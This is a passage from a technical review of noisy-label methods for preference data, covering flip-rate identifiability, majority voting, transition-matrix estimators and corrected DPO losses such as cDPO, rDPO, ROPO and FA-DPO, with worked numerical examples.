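Even if the developer separates the two groups in the mixed dataset, they cannot tell from the labels whether the second group has a flip rate of 60%, or a flip rate of 40% with the names of the clean labels exchanged, because both fit equally well. In general, replacing p with 1 − p, e1 with 1 − e2, and e2 with 1 − e1 leaves the distribution of observed labels unchanged.

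The usual solution is to assume that raters are right more often than wrong. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) requires such an assumption about only one designated rater. In the mixed dataset, however, a method that assumes raters are mostly right would report a 40% error rate for the second group instead of the true 60%, and would treat the worse response as the clean choice on 30% of all pairs.

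When flip rates vary between items, the assumption has to hold separately for each group of items, because the names can be exchanged in one group without affecting the others. It therefore isn't enough for raters to be reliable on average. The assumption is most likely to fail on questions where a shared misconception or a persuasive falsehood misleads most people, which are also the questions where correction would be most valuable.

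### Majority votes

Developers often collect several labels per pair and keep the majority choice. With three independent raters who each err 10% of the time, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of pairs. If each rater instead errs 60% of the time, the majority is wrong on 64.8% of pairs (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). The table shows how often the majority is wrong as the number of raters grows.

| Raters per pair | 25% errors on every pair | Pairs with 10% errors | Pairs with 60% errors | Mixed dataset overall |
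|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 2.8% | 64.8% | 21.4% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 73.3% | 22.1% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30% |

In the mixed dataset, going from one rater to three improves the labels a little, but going from three to nine makes them slightly worse. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that with unlimited voters, the majority is wrong exactly as often as a shared cause pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. It also shows that correlated voters are equivalent to only a limited number of independent ones, measured by the variance of the vote share. In the mixed dataset, the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.28, so even a very large group is equivalent to at most 3.6 independent raters.

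Weighting votes by each rater's reliability doesn't correct for correlation between votes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a case in which a method is given every judge's true error rates but still predicts the wrong label because it treats correlated votes as independent.

### Preferences and irrationality

The length example is a special case of a general difficulty in learning what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) considers an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which describes how the person turns wants into actions, including any biases.

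"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" proves that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because some planner always connects the two. The same behaviour might come from a person who wants nothing and acts by rote, one who wants to do exactly what they do and is perfectly rational, or one who wants the opposite and always chooses the worst action. Reversing both the reward and the planner never changes the predicted behaviour.

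Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the reversal with a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Two opposite goals could lead her to make this call. She may want Bob's money and expect to win because the odds favour her, or she may want Bob to win and call because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest theory, a common way to decide between theories that fit equally well, fails here. The absurd explanations are little longer than a description of the behaviour itself, and reversing the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to an explanation's length. Their claim that a sensible explanation would be much longer than the absurd ones is weaker, because their arguments for it are mostly qualitative and a complicated explanation could still be the shortest one that produces complicated human behaviour.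 The point about reversal doesn't depend on that claim, and it is the closest parallel to the swapped labels, since a rater who usually picks the worse response by one standard usually picks the better one by the opposite standard.

The three-label theorem is consistent with this result because it assumes that raters' errors are independent, which rules out some possible planners. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that any solution needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which observation alone cannot supply. They suggest that humans share such assumptions, since people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

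### Which assumptions are enough?

Several assumptions, used by the algorithms in the next section, make flip rates identifiable. One is that the flip rates are the same for every item and that the clean label is certain for some items. The recorded probability q then ranges from e2, where the second response is certainly better, to 1 − e1, where the first is, so its minimum and maximum give both rates. This is a very strong assumption for preference data, because it rules out both errors driven by an item's difficulty and a bias towards longer responses.

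Hanada and Futami use a weaker version that needs only two raters. The raters can have different flip rates, but they must make independent errors and keep the same rates across two groups of items. The groups must also differ in how often the clean label is positive. Such groups are hard to find in preference data. If the order of the responses is random, the first response is better half the time in any group chosen without regard to order, so the groups won't differ as required. A developer could instead group pairs by whether the first response is longer, but a bias towards length would then give the groups different flip rates.

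Features of the item can also replace extra labels. Liu and colleagues proved that, within a group with constant flip rates, one noisy label per item is enough if the item also has two informative features, and the noisy label and both features are independent of one another given the clean label. Length and confidence would not qualify if they influence raters' errors. Another option is to borrow labels from similar items, which works for photographs. One study cited by Liu and colleagues found that over 99% of items shared a clean label with their two nearest neighbours when the features were learned from clean labels. But in preference data, a single wrong number can give two nearly identical pairs opposite winners.

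Li, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise*, assume that each item has one part that determines the clean label and another that contributes to the errors. If a learner can recover the part that contributes to the errors, a version of the transition matrix becomes identifiable. To apply this to length, the developer would have to assume that length does not affect which response is truly better, but whether it does was the original question.

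A developer can also change what raters compare. Xu and colleagues wrote the same content in a terse and a wordy version, assumed the two were equal in quality, and measured the effect of wordiness directly from model judges' choices between them. The evidence grew as they added more content. But the effect is an error only if the two versions are equal in quality, which is a reasonable assumption for empty padding but not for an explanation that helps a beginner.

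Finally, the developer can specify which biases people may have and estimate their strength together with the preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) did this for false beliefs and temptation, and found that a few observed actions often fit several explanations. *Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that assuming the wrong type of irrationality made the inferred rewards much less accurate, while assuming the right type with the wrong strength was often good enough. If this carries over to raters, a developer gains more from knowing which features mislead them than from measuring each effect precisely. The researchers could check the inferred rewards against true rewards they had chosen themselves, but a developer needs reference labels to do the same.

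## How do the estimators of the transition matrix work?

An estimator of the transition matrix takes recorded labels and returns flip rates. The labels alone do not determine those rates, so every estimator also needs an assumption. Researchers chose most of these assumptions for photographs, and some suit pairs of texts badly.

Once a developer has the rates, they can use them in two standard ways, described by Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*. Forward correction takes the model's prediction p for the clean label, converts it to a prediction for the recorded label with the formula (1 − e1)p + e2(1 − p), and compares the result with the recorded label. Backward correction reweights the losses instead. With a flip rate of 20% in both directions, a recorded "first" counts as 1.33 times the loss for "first" minus 0.33 times the loss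 for "second". On average this equals the loss on clean labels, but individual losses can be negative, which makes training unstable. Hanada and Futami use a correction of this kind to recalibrate a model's probabilities, and they limit the instability by fitting only one or two parameters. Patrini and colleagues found that forward correction worked better, and that the main weakness was the estimate of the flip rates.

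### Anchor points

An anchor point is an item whose clean label is almost certain, so the share of contrary labels on it gives the flip rate directly. Patrini and colleagues estimate the rates without any clean labels:

1. Train a model on the recorded labels, so that it predicts the recorded probability for every item.
2. For each class, find the item with the highest predicted probability of that class and treat it as the anchor.
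3. Take the flip rates from the model's predictions for the anchors.

This works if anchors exist, the model's predictions are accurate, and the noise is class-conditional, so that the rates at the anchors hold everywhere.

The last condition fails if raters err more on hard pairs, because anchors are easy pairs. Suppose raters err 5% of the time when the winner is obvious and 35% of the time when judging takes expertise. The anchors come from the obvious pairs, so the estimated error rate is 5%. On an expert pair where the first response is certainly better, 65% of the recorded labels favour it. Correcting for a 5% error rate raises this only to 67%, although the clean probability is 100%.

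On matters of taste, the estimated flip rate can be too high. If people's considered views split 90 to 10 on even the clearest pair in a dataset, the dataset has no anchor. The procedure still uses that pair as one and returns a flip rate of 10%, although nobody made a mistake.

A single matrix also can't represent a bias towards long answers if the classes are "first is better" and "second is better" and the order is random. If a developer changed the classes to "longer is better" and "shorter is better", the bias would be class-conditional noise, and the anchors would reveal it, but only if it were as strong on obvious pairs as on close ones. If few people choose a long answer that is plainly wrong, but many choose the longer one when they are unsure, the anchors will show almost no bias.

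Step 2 has a further weakness, because it relies on one prediction per class, and the highest prediction is often too high by chance. De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, replace the single anchor with a group. For each class, they use half of the data to train a selector, which must accept a minimum share of items while keeping contrary recorded labels among them as rare as possible. They then count the recorded labels of the accepted items in the other half. For two classes, they prove that with probability 1 − δ the error in a flip rate is at most

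2(R + ε) / (1 − e1 − e2) + √(2 ln(2/δ) / m)

Here m is the number of accepted items in the second half. R is the lowest share of items with the wrong clean label that any selector could achieve, and ε is how much the share of contrary recorded labels exceeds its lowest possible value. R is zero if there are enough perfect anchors, but the bound holds even if there are no perfect anchors.

This is an advance on earlier estimators, which had no guarantee for a finite dataset, but the guarantee is loose. In their experiments, de Juan and colleagues required at least one accepted item for every 200 in the dataset. A dataset of 160,000 pairs might then have 800 accepted pairs, and the second term alone would be about 10 percentage points at 95% confidence. Actual errors are probably much smaller. On Letter and MNIST, two character-recognition datasets, the error kept falling as the data grew,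 while the single-anchor method's error levelled off.

The method still assumes class-conditional noise. De Juan and colleagues note that this assumption has worked in practice even where noise may vary between items. On preference data, though, the selector would search for the pairs with the fewest contrary labels, which are the easy ones. More data would give a more precise estimate of the flip rate on those easy pairs.

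### Confident learning

Cleanlab, the program used to audit preference datasets in an earlier section, implements the method introduced in *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019). The method needs the recorded labels and a model's predicted probabilities for items that the model did not train on. The table gives a worked example with eight pairs.

| Pair | Recorded label | Predicted chance that the first is better | Estimated clean label |
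|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 95% | First |
| 2 | First | 90% | First |
| 3 | First | 75% | First |
| 4 | First | 20% | Second (flagged) |
| 5 | Second | 5% | Second |
| 6 | Second | 15% | Second |
| 7 | Second | 40% | Not counted |
| 8 | Second | 80% | First (flagged) |

The first step is to set a threshold for each class, equal to the average predicted probability of that class among items that carry its label. For "first", the average of 95%, 90%, 75% and 20% is 70%. For "second", the average of 95%, 85%, 60% and 20% is 65%. A pair counts towards a class if its predicted probability reaches the threshold for that class. Pair 4 has an 80% predicted chance of being "second", so it counts as a "second" mislabelled as "first". Pair 7 reaches neither threshold.

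The counts give a table of recorded labels against estimated clean labels, which Northcutt and colleagues call the confident joint. Of the counted pairs recorded as "first", three appear correct and one appears wrong. Of those recorded as "second", two appear correct and one appears wrong. The method scales each row to add up to the number of pairs recorded with that label, so the three counted "second" pairs represent all four. This gives flip rates of about 31% when the first response is better and 27% when the second is. The developer can then remove the flagged pairs and train on the rest, weighted to make up for the removals.

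The thresholds compensate for a model that is more confident about one class than another, but not for one that has learned the raters' bias. Northcutt and colleagues assume that the noise is class-conditional and that each item has one true label, and preference data can violate both assumptions.

Honest disagreement is enough to cause false flags. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first response in half of the pairs, 70% prefer the second in the other half, and nobody errs. Even a perfect model would give the method thresholds of 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Every minority label contradicts a 70% prediction, which exceeds the threshold, so the method would flag 30% of the labels although none are wrong. This is another reason not to trust the flagged shares as error rates.

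The flags are more useful for deciding which labels a person should check. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used them this way. A wrong flag then takes some of the reviewer's time but does not remove a minority view from the data.

### Borrowing labels from neighbours

The theorem on three labels per item is little help to a developer who has only one label per item. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) takes the other two labels from similar items. It assumes that an item and its two nearest neighbours have the same clean label, but nobody needs to know which label that is. The estimator finds each item's neighbours, counts how often each combination of three recorded labels occurs, and solves for the flip rates that would produce those counts. If the two classes are equally common and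 have the same flip rate e, all three labels agree with probability 1 − 3e(1 − e). For example, agreement on 52% of the triples implies a flip rate of 20%.

The first difficulty with pairs of texts is defining a neighbour. Swapping two responses leaves the content unchanged but reverses the label, so the features have to represent the difference between the responses as well as their content. Even then, neighbouring pairs can have different clean labels. If each neighbour independently shared the item's clean label only 80% of the time, the labels of the item and its two neighbours would all agree in 64% of triples even without rater error, and the formula would give a flip rate of about 14%.

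In *Beyond Images*, Zhu, Wang and Liu (2022) tested three estimators on tables of data and text classification tasks with average flip rates of around 30%. The estimators were confident learning, the neighbour method, and one based on anchor points. The error was around 0.05 or more in 83% of tests and around 0.1 or more in 57%. For two classes, an error of 0.1 means the flip rates are wrong by 10 percentage points on average. Guessing 50% for both rates, without looking at the data, would be wrong by 20 points. Earlier reported errors for the same methods were about 0.05 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories. An error of that size is less serious there because flip rates can range more widely.

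Zhu, Wang and Liu blame uninformative features, such as the traces of common words in a text's representation, which make unrelated items look similar. They split the features into uncorrelated parts and give more weight to the parts that best predict the recorded labels, which improved the estimates. This could backfire with biased raters. If raters favour long answers, length helps to predict their labels, so the method would give length more weight. Pairs with similar differences in length would then become neighbours whether or not they had the same winner.

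A weaker assumption is that similar items have similar flip rates. *Part-dependent Label Noise* (2020) breaks items into parts, learns a matrix for each part from anchor points, and combines these to approximate each item's matrix. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) train a network to output a matrix for each item without using a fixed list of parts. They penalize the network when neighbouring items with the same recorded label have different matrices. To support the assumption, they cite psychological research suggesting that people tend to give similar-looking items the same label.

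Similar texts plausibly have similar flip rates, since raters who struggle with one question about drug doses will probably struggle with the next. But the smoothness assumption doesn't distinguish a bias towards length from a real preference for it. A bias that grows steadily with the difference in length satisfies the assumption, and if the preference is real, every flip rate is zero, so there is no smoothness penalty. Cheng and colleagues argue that their assumption should determine the matrix uniquely given unlimited data, but both explanations are smooth and fit the labels equally well. Their method also starts from a set of items with confidently inferred labels, so whether it finds the bias depends on that set.

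### Networks that start from the most probable label

One way to build such a set is to look for each item's most probable clean label, called its Bayes label. If 73% of an item's clean labels favour response A, its Bayes label is A. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, estimate the probability of each recorded label given the Bayes label.

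Yang and colleagues' method needs an upper limit ρ on the flip rates. If the two responses are equally likely to be better and every error favours the first, the recorded probability of "first" is at most (1 + ρ)/2. A higher recorded probability is possible only if the first response is more likely to be better. With ρ = 30%, the cutoff is 65%. They collect the items that pass the cutoff, train a network on them to predict the transition matrix from an item's content, and use the predicted matrices for forward correction on the whole dataset.

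The network can output two different flip rates for each pair, so it can represent a bias towards length. Whether it learns one depends on the collected items. If a persuasive falsehood wins 70% of the recorded labels, the pair passes the 65% cutoff with the wrong Bayes label. The network then learns to treat the 30% of raters who chose the true answer as mistaken. A developer could raise ρ to allow for such cases, but fewer items would pass the cutoff, and most of those would be easy.

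Yang and colleagues generated artificial noise with a limit of 60% but set ρ to 30% in the method, so their guarantee did not apply to their tests. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of labels flipped, the method still classified 72.0% of images correctly, compared with 65.9% for the part-dependent method and 58.6% for plain training.

However, a reward model has to learn the size of the gap between two scores as well as which response wins. If honest opinion favours A by 73% to 27%, the transition from the Bayes label counts the 27% as flipped labels. Correcting for them makes A the certain winner, and the fitted gap grows without limit instead of settling at 1.

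### Confidence scores and single flip rates

Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, start from the chance that a given recorded label is correct. If 70% of labels on a pair favour the first response, those labels are right 80% of the time, and the labels favouring the second are right 90% of the time, then

p = 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59

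The flip rates are then e1 = 0.03/0.59, or 5%, and e2 = 0.14/0.41, or 34%. Accurate scores therefore provide the information that the labels lack, including the direction of the errors.

A dataset with one label per item has a score only for the recorded label. Berthon and colleagues fill in the missing rates with averages and alternate between updating the matrix and training the classifier. With many classes, they also need anchor points and an assumption about which wrong label replaces the true one. With two classes, that assumption is unnecessary because there is only one wrong label.

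When a model assigns the labels, its output probabilities can serve as the scores. Human raters can say how sure they are or how much better one response is, and the repeat test in an earlier section suggests that "much better" is more stable than "slightly better". But a rater's confidence is not the same as the probability of being right. A rater who believes a fluent false answer will probably feel sure of the choice. Berthon and colleagues' method held up on artificial data when they added random errors to the scores. Those errors were equally likely to raise or lower any score before clipping, whereas real scores may be too high on the pairs that mislead people.

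Other methods reduce each item's matrix to a single number. Zhang and Sugiyama (2021) approximate it with a confidence value. For two classes, Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, give each item one flip rate that applies in both directions. They show that if the rates are correct, minimizing the corrected loss on noisy labels gives the lowest error on clean labels. This holds for common losses, such as the one used in Bradley–Terry training. They also offer several ways to estimate the rates that need little computation. Their experiments cover images, audio and tables, but not text.

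Estimating one flip rate per pair is far easier than estimating two, but it assumes there is no directional error. Menon and colleagues proved that under this noise model, training without the correction already finds the right winner given enough data, so the correction can only help a model learn faster or recover the size of the reward gap. The labels do not determine that size. For the earlier pair with a recorded probability of 70%, the correct gap is 0.85 if the flip rate is zero and infinite if it is 30%.

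### Several raters per pair

When several people label the same pairs, a learner can estimate how reliable each person is from how often they agree. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method does this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the clean labels and re-estimating the raters' error rates. The full method gives each rater a transition matrix. The example below gives each rater one error rate for both directions and assumes that the two responses are equally likely to be better.

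Three raters, X, Y and Z, judge 100 pairs. The method starts by treating the majority choice as the clean label. X disagrees with the other two on 5 pairs, Y on 10 and Z on 25, so the initial error rates are 5%, 10% and 25%. The method then uses these rates to calculate how likely the majority is to be right. When X disagrees with Y and Z, the majority is right only if X erred and the others did not, which has weight 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.034. It is wrong only if Y and Z both erred and X did not, which has weight 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.024. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.034/(0.034 + 0.024), or about 59%.

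| Rater who disagrees | Pairs | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60 | 99.8% |
| X | 5 | 58.7% |
| Y | 10 | 86.4% |
| Z | 25 | 98.3% |

The method now counts errors again, weighting each possible clean label by its probability. This completes one iteration and gives error rates of 4.8% for X, 11.2% for Y and 28.1% for Z. After many more iterations, the rates settle at 1.7%, 13.8% and 29.3%. By then, X is right with probability 79% on the pairs where X disagrees with both Y and Z, so the method chooses X's label over the majority's there.

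This improves on a majority vote if the raters err independently. But the same labels on the 100 pairs could come from two raters, X and Y, who both favour long answers, and a third, Z, who checks the facts. X and Y then agree because they make the same mistakes, and the method gives Z the highest error rate. On the 25 pairs where Z found something the others missed, it would assign a probability close to 1 that Z is wrong.

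Whitehill and colleagues added difficulty to this model in 2009. Their model gives each rater an ability α and each item an ease β, which is always positive, and sets the probability of a correct label at

1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

A rater with an ability of 2 is wrong about 5% of the time on an item with an ease of 1.5, and 40% of the time on an item with an ease of 0.2. The clean labels, abilities and ease values are all unknown, so this method also uses expectation-maximisation.

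Suppose three raters all start with an ability of 1, and two pairs both start with an ease of 1. The raters split two to one on the first pair and agree on the second. At these initial values, each label is right with probability 73%, so a pair gets 2.19 correct labels out of three on average. On the split pair, the majority is right with probability 73%, so the expected number of correct labels is 0.73 × 2 + 0.27 × 1 = 1.73. This is below 2.19, so the update lowers the pair's ease. On the unanimous pair, the shared answer is right with probability 95%, so the expected number is 2.86, which is above 2.19, and the update raises the pair's ease. The update adjusts the abilities in a similar way.

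The model assumes that people err more on hard items, but the error rate of a rater with positive ability only approaches 50% as items become harder and never passes it. The model therefore cannot represent a question that misleads most competent people. If all three raters fall for the same misconception, the update classifies the pair as easy and raises the probability it assigns to the wrong answer.

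Most preference pairs have only one label, and neither method works on such pairs without further structure. Berthon and colleagues cite work by Khetan and colleagues that jointly trains a classifier and estimates each worker's skill, so that one label per item is enough. The classifier in effect replaces the other raters, but it reproduces any bias it learned from them.

### Why correction can fail with the true matrix

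When loss correction works less well than expected, researchers have usually blamed poor estimates of the transition matrix. Feng, Zhi and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Deconstructing the Failure of Ideal Noise Correction* by giving forward correction the true matrix. Test accuracy on photographs rose early in training, then fell, and ended no higher than with training without correction.

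The cause is memorisation. With a flip rate of 20%, the corrected loss for a recorded label of "first" is −log(0.8p + 0.2(1 − p)), where p is the model's probability that the clean label is "first". This loss is lowest when p is 1. A network flexible enough to fit each item separately will therefore predict the recorded label with certainty, just as it would without correction. The same happens with two classes whenever the flip rates add up to less than 1.

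Correction slows the network's fitting of wrong labels. If the model gives "first" a 10% chance and the recorded label is "first", plain training pushes the score up with a strength of 0.9. With the correction, the strength is about 0.21, because the label is probably wrong. This explains the early peak in accuracy, but with enough training the network still fits the wrong label.

*Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) reaches a related result for individual items, finding that loss correction probably helps on those that appear often in the training data but has a substantial chance of failing on rare ones. Nearly every preference pair is unique, although a model may treat similar pairs alike. Feng and colleagues also found that correction improved as they raised the number of labels per item from one to ten, until it came close to a method that could identify every clean label.

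Reward models may suffer less from memorisation, because they start from a pretrained language model and developers usually train them for only a few passes over the data. Feng and colleagues found clear benefits from correction when they trained only a simple classifier on top of a pretrained network. On CIFAR-10 with 90% noise, this approach, combined with training on blends of images, reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 42.9% for ordinary forward correction. Limiting memorisation in these ways doesn't help when the matrix is wrong. Their experiment shows that a good estimate of the matrix is not enough, but it doesn't show that estimation is easy or unimportant.

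### Accuracy on real labels

Most tests of these estimators use images with labels that the researchers flipped themselves. The usual test with real errors is Clothing1M, a million photographs of clothes from the web. Its labels came automatically from the information surrounding each photograph, as Berthon and colleagues explain, although Yang and colleagues call the errors human. The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) cites a statistical test that ruled out the possibility that Clothing1M's noise is independent of the image. The dataset is therefore a fair test of how the estimators handle instance-dependent noise, but not of how they handle errors in people's judgement.

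The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly, as reported in three papers. Co-teaching and DivideMix try to pick out the correctly labelled items instead of estimating a matrix.

| Method | Berthon and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | – | 68.9 | 69.0 |
| Forward correction with one matrix | 60.6 | 69.9 | 69.8 |
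| Part-dependent matrices | – | 70.1 | – |
| Network based on Bayes labels | – | 73.3 | – |
| Confidence scores | 73.4 | – | – |
| Correction with pretraining and blended images | – | – | 72.2 |
| Co-teaching | 70.1 | 60.2 | – |
| DivideMix | – | – | 74.8 |

Only comparisons within a column are reliable, because the results for forward correction and co-teaching each differ by more than 9 points between papers, more than most of the gains the papers report. Within the columns, one matrix for the whole dataset improves on plain training by about 1 point, and the network based on Bayes labels improves on it by more than 4. The confidence scores came from a model trained on Clothing1M's clean labels, an advantage the other methods in that column lacked. Blending images without any correction reached 71.3% in Feng and colleagues' comparison, so the correction may contribute little to the 72.2%.

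There is less evidence on text. Patrini and colleagues tested their corrections on film reviews with artificially flipped labels, and Northcutt and colleagues improved a classifier of Amazon reviews by removing suspect labels. Both tasks are easier than judging preference pairs, because a review usually contains many words that show whether the writer was pleased, while a single false sentence can decide which of two answers is better.

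## Do corrected training losses work on preference data?

A corrected loss uses flip rates to adjust what the model learns from each recorded label. With the right rates and enough labels, the model learns the clean preferences. For preference data, developers have to guess the rates or estimate them during training. Most experiments that support these losses use errors the researchers added themselves.

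### Forward and backward correction

As the previous section explained, forward correction converts p, the model's probability that the first response is better, into a prediction for the recorded label. If the record has "first", the loss is

−log((1 − e1)p + e2(1 − p))

Backward correction, which Natarajan and colleagues introduced in 2013, reweights the losses instead. If the record has "first", it uses

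((1 − e2) × loss for "first" − e1 × loss for "second") / (1 − e1 − e2)

When the recorded choice is "second", the two responses and the two rates swap places in both formulas. With unlimited data, both corrections lead a flexible model to the clean probability, (q − e2) / (1 − e1 − e2), where q is the recorded probability. In an early example of forward correction, Christiano and colleagues (2017) adjusted for random answers with a 5% flip rate on every pair.

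Two variants of DPO assume a single flip rate e for all pairs. cDPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, averages the ordinary DPO losses for the two possible choices, with weight 1 − e on the recorded choice and e on the other. rDPO, which Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, applies backward correction with both flip rates set to e.

Xu and colleagues compare such methods by their gradient weight, which measures how strongly one label pushes the score gap towards the recorded choice. Let p now be the model's probability for the recorded choice. Under plain DPO the weight is 1 − p, and a label for the other choice would pull the opposite way with weight p. The remaining weights follow from these two:

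- cDPO: (1 − e)(1 − p) − ep = 1 − p − e
- rDPO: ((1 − e)(1 − p) + ep) / (1 − 2e) = 1 − p + e/(1 − 2e)
- Forward correction: (1 − p) × (1 − 2e)p / ((1 − 2e)p + e)

The table gives the weights for a flip rate of 20%.

| Model's probability for the recorded choice | DPO | cDPO | rDPO | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
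| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |

Forward and backward correction agree on average but treat surprising labels in opposite ways. When the model gives the recorded choice a 10% chance, rDPO, which uses backward correction, produces a gradient nearly six times as large as forward correction does. Forward correction discounts the label as a likely mistake. That discounting protects a good model from careless clicks, but if the model already favours a persuasive falsehood, labels from the raters who checked the facts also have little effect.

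The rDPO weight never falls below e/(1 − 2e), or 0.33 in the table, so each label keeps pushing the score gap in its own direction. Conflicting labels on similar pairs can balance this push. But if a pair has only one label and resembles no other pair, its score gap keeps growing at a steady rate for as long as training continues.

cDPO stops at a probability of 80%, where its weight reaches zero. That is a sensible target for a single label if one response is certainly better and the label has an 80% chance of being right. However, cDPO does not undo the noise. Suppose 90% of clean labels favour the first response and raters flip 20% of them, so that 74% of recorded labels favour it. cDPO in effect flips 20% of the labels again and settles at 64%, even further from 90%.

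### One flip rate for every pair

A more recent method is forward correction in a different form. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the loss

−log((exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1))

where Δ is the score gap in favour of the recorded choice and a = e/(1 − e). Because p = exp(Δ)/(exp(Δ) + 1), this differs from the forward loss with a single rate only by a constant. They offer one version for reward models and one for DPO.

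Their main theoretical claim is that developers do not need to know the exact flip rate. They prove that the loss still leads to the right solution if the assumed rate is higher than the true one, and suggest that one sufficiently high rate can cover noise that varies between pairs. But they assume that every pair has a certain winner. If honest opinion splits 70 to 30 and nobody errs, an assumed flip rate of 20% turns the split into 83 to 17, and a rate of 30% or more turns it into certainty. A developer who sets the rate high to be safe would therefore erase honest disagreement. If every pair does have a certain winner and every flip rate is below one half, plain training also finds the winners eventually, so the corrected loss can help only by speeding up learning or reducing overfitting.

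Symmetric losses can be used without knowing the noise rate. A loss is symmetric if its values for the two possible labels always add up to the same constant. For example, if the loss is 1 minus the probability of the recorded choice, the two values are 1 − p and p, which add up to 1. Under uniform noise at rate e, the expected loss is (1 − 2e) times the clean loss, plus a constant, so the same model minimises both. Nishimori and colleagues justified this family of losses with their argument about random ordering. However, the loss in this example discards the strength of a preference, because its best prediction is certainty for whichever response most labels favour, whether they split 55 to 45 or 95 to 5.

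*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) combines DPO with this symmetric loss. Its gradient weight is proportional to (1 − p)(1 + αp), where a larger α gives the symmetric part more influence. With α = 10, a label to which the model assigns almost no probability gets about a third of the maximum weight, whereas DPO would give it the most weight. Training alternates with a filter that drops the pairs with the highest losses, up to a fixed share, and the method samples new responses to make up for the discarded prompts.

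The filter works only if wrong labels have higher losses than right ones before training ends, and Liang and colleagues show that this is difficult with DPO. If 60% of clean labels favour the better response and raters flip 30% of labels, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before DPO's losses are sure to separate a wrong label from a right one. They report that with their own loss, flipping 40% of labels lowered the win rate by at most 4%. But the theory assumes uniform noise. When Xu and colleagues tested ROPO with flips that depended on features of the pair, its accuracy fell from 70.8% with no added flips to 54.1% with 40% flipped.

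Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization*, let the flip rate vary between raters. Their method, RPO, alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates the probability that each label is correct from the model's prediction and the rater's reliability. If a rater is right 90% of the time and the model gives the recorded choice a 5% chance, the label is correct with probability 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%.
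2. It trains the model with a weight of 32% on the recorded choice and 68% on the other, and updates the rater's reliability to the average probability that their labels are correct.

For DPO, the resulting gradient equals that of forward correction with a separate error rate for each rater. Cao and colleagues prove that the reliabilities converge to their true values if the model already predicts the shared preference perfectly. They report gains of up to 7.0% on AlpacaEval 2 and 5.4% on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chatbot answers. The method treats minority views as errors because it is designed to learn a single collective preference. Like the Dawid–Skene method, it would also assign high reliability to raters who share a bias and low reliability to those who don't share it.

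### How equal flip rates can strengthen a bias

All these methods assume that a pair's label is equally likely to be flipped whichever response is better. If the two responses are equally likely to be better, such errors leave the recorded labels split 50 to 50. Under this assumption, any other split must come from real preferences.

Suppose one of two responses agrees with the user, both are equally likely to be better, and a bias gives the agreeable response 65% of the labels, as the rough Chatbot Arena flip rates imply. Training without correction learns a 65% preference for the agreeable response. Forward or backward correction with a 20% flip rate strengthens the bias, raising the preference to (0.65 − 0.2)/0.6 = 75%, because it treats some of the labels against the agreeable response as mistakes. cDPO with the same flip rate lowers the preference from 65% to 59%, which is closer to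 the correct 50%, but only because it weakens every preference, including the correct ones.

### FA-DPO: a flip rate for each pair

FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip*, is forward correction with a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic model estimates the rate from the responses' length, perplexity (how improbable their text is under the language model), and implicit DPO reward. Its inputs are the average of each quantity over the two responses and the absolute difference between them.

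Training starts with a warm-up that fits the flip model, then alternates between batches that update the flip model and batches that update the language model. Both kinds of batch use the forward loss. When an estimated flip rate exceeds 50%, the loss pushes the language model towards the response the rater rejected.

Xu and colleagues prove that the corrected loss has the same best solution as training on clean labels, provided the flip rates are known and none is exactly 50%. They also prove that the flip model converges quickly to the right parameters, provided the language model already predicts the clean preferences exactly, the features vary enough, and no clean probability is close to one half. Each proof therefore assumes what the other half of the algorithm has to learn, and neither shows that the two halves succeed together. Different combinations of preferences and flip rates can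 fit the labels equally well, so the labels alone can't show which combination is right.

The experimental results look impressive. The table shows how often a 1-billion-parameter model correctly ranked test pairs from UltraFeedback. The last column is a calculation, explained below.

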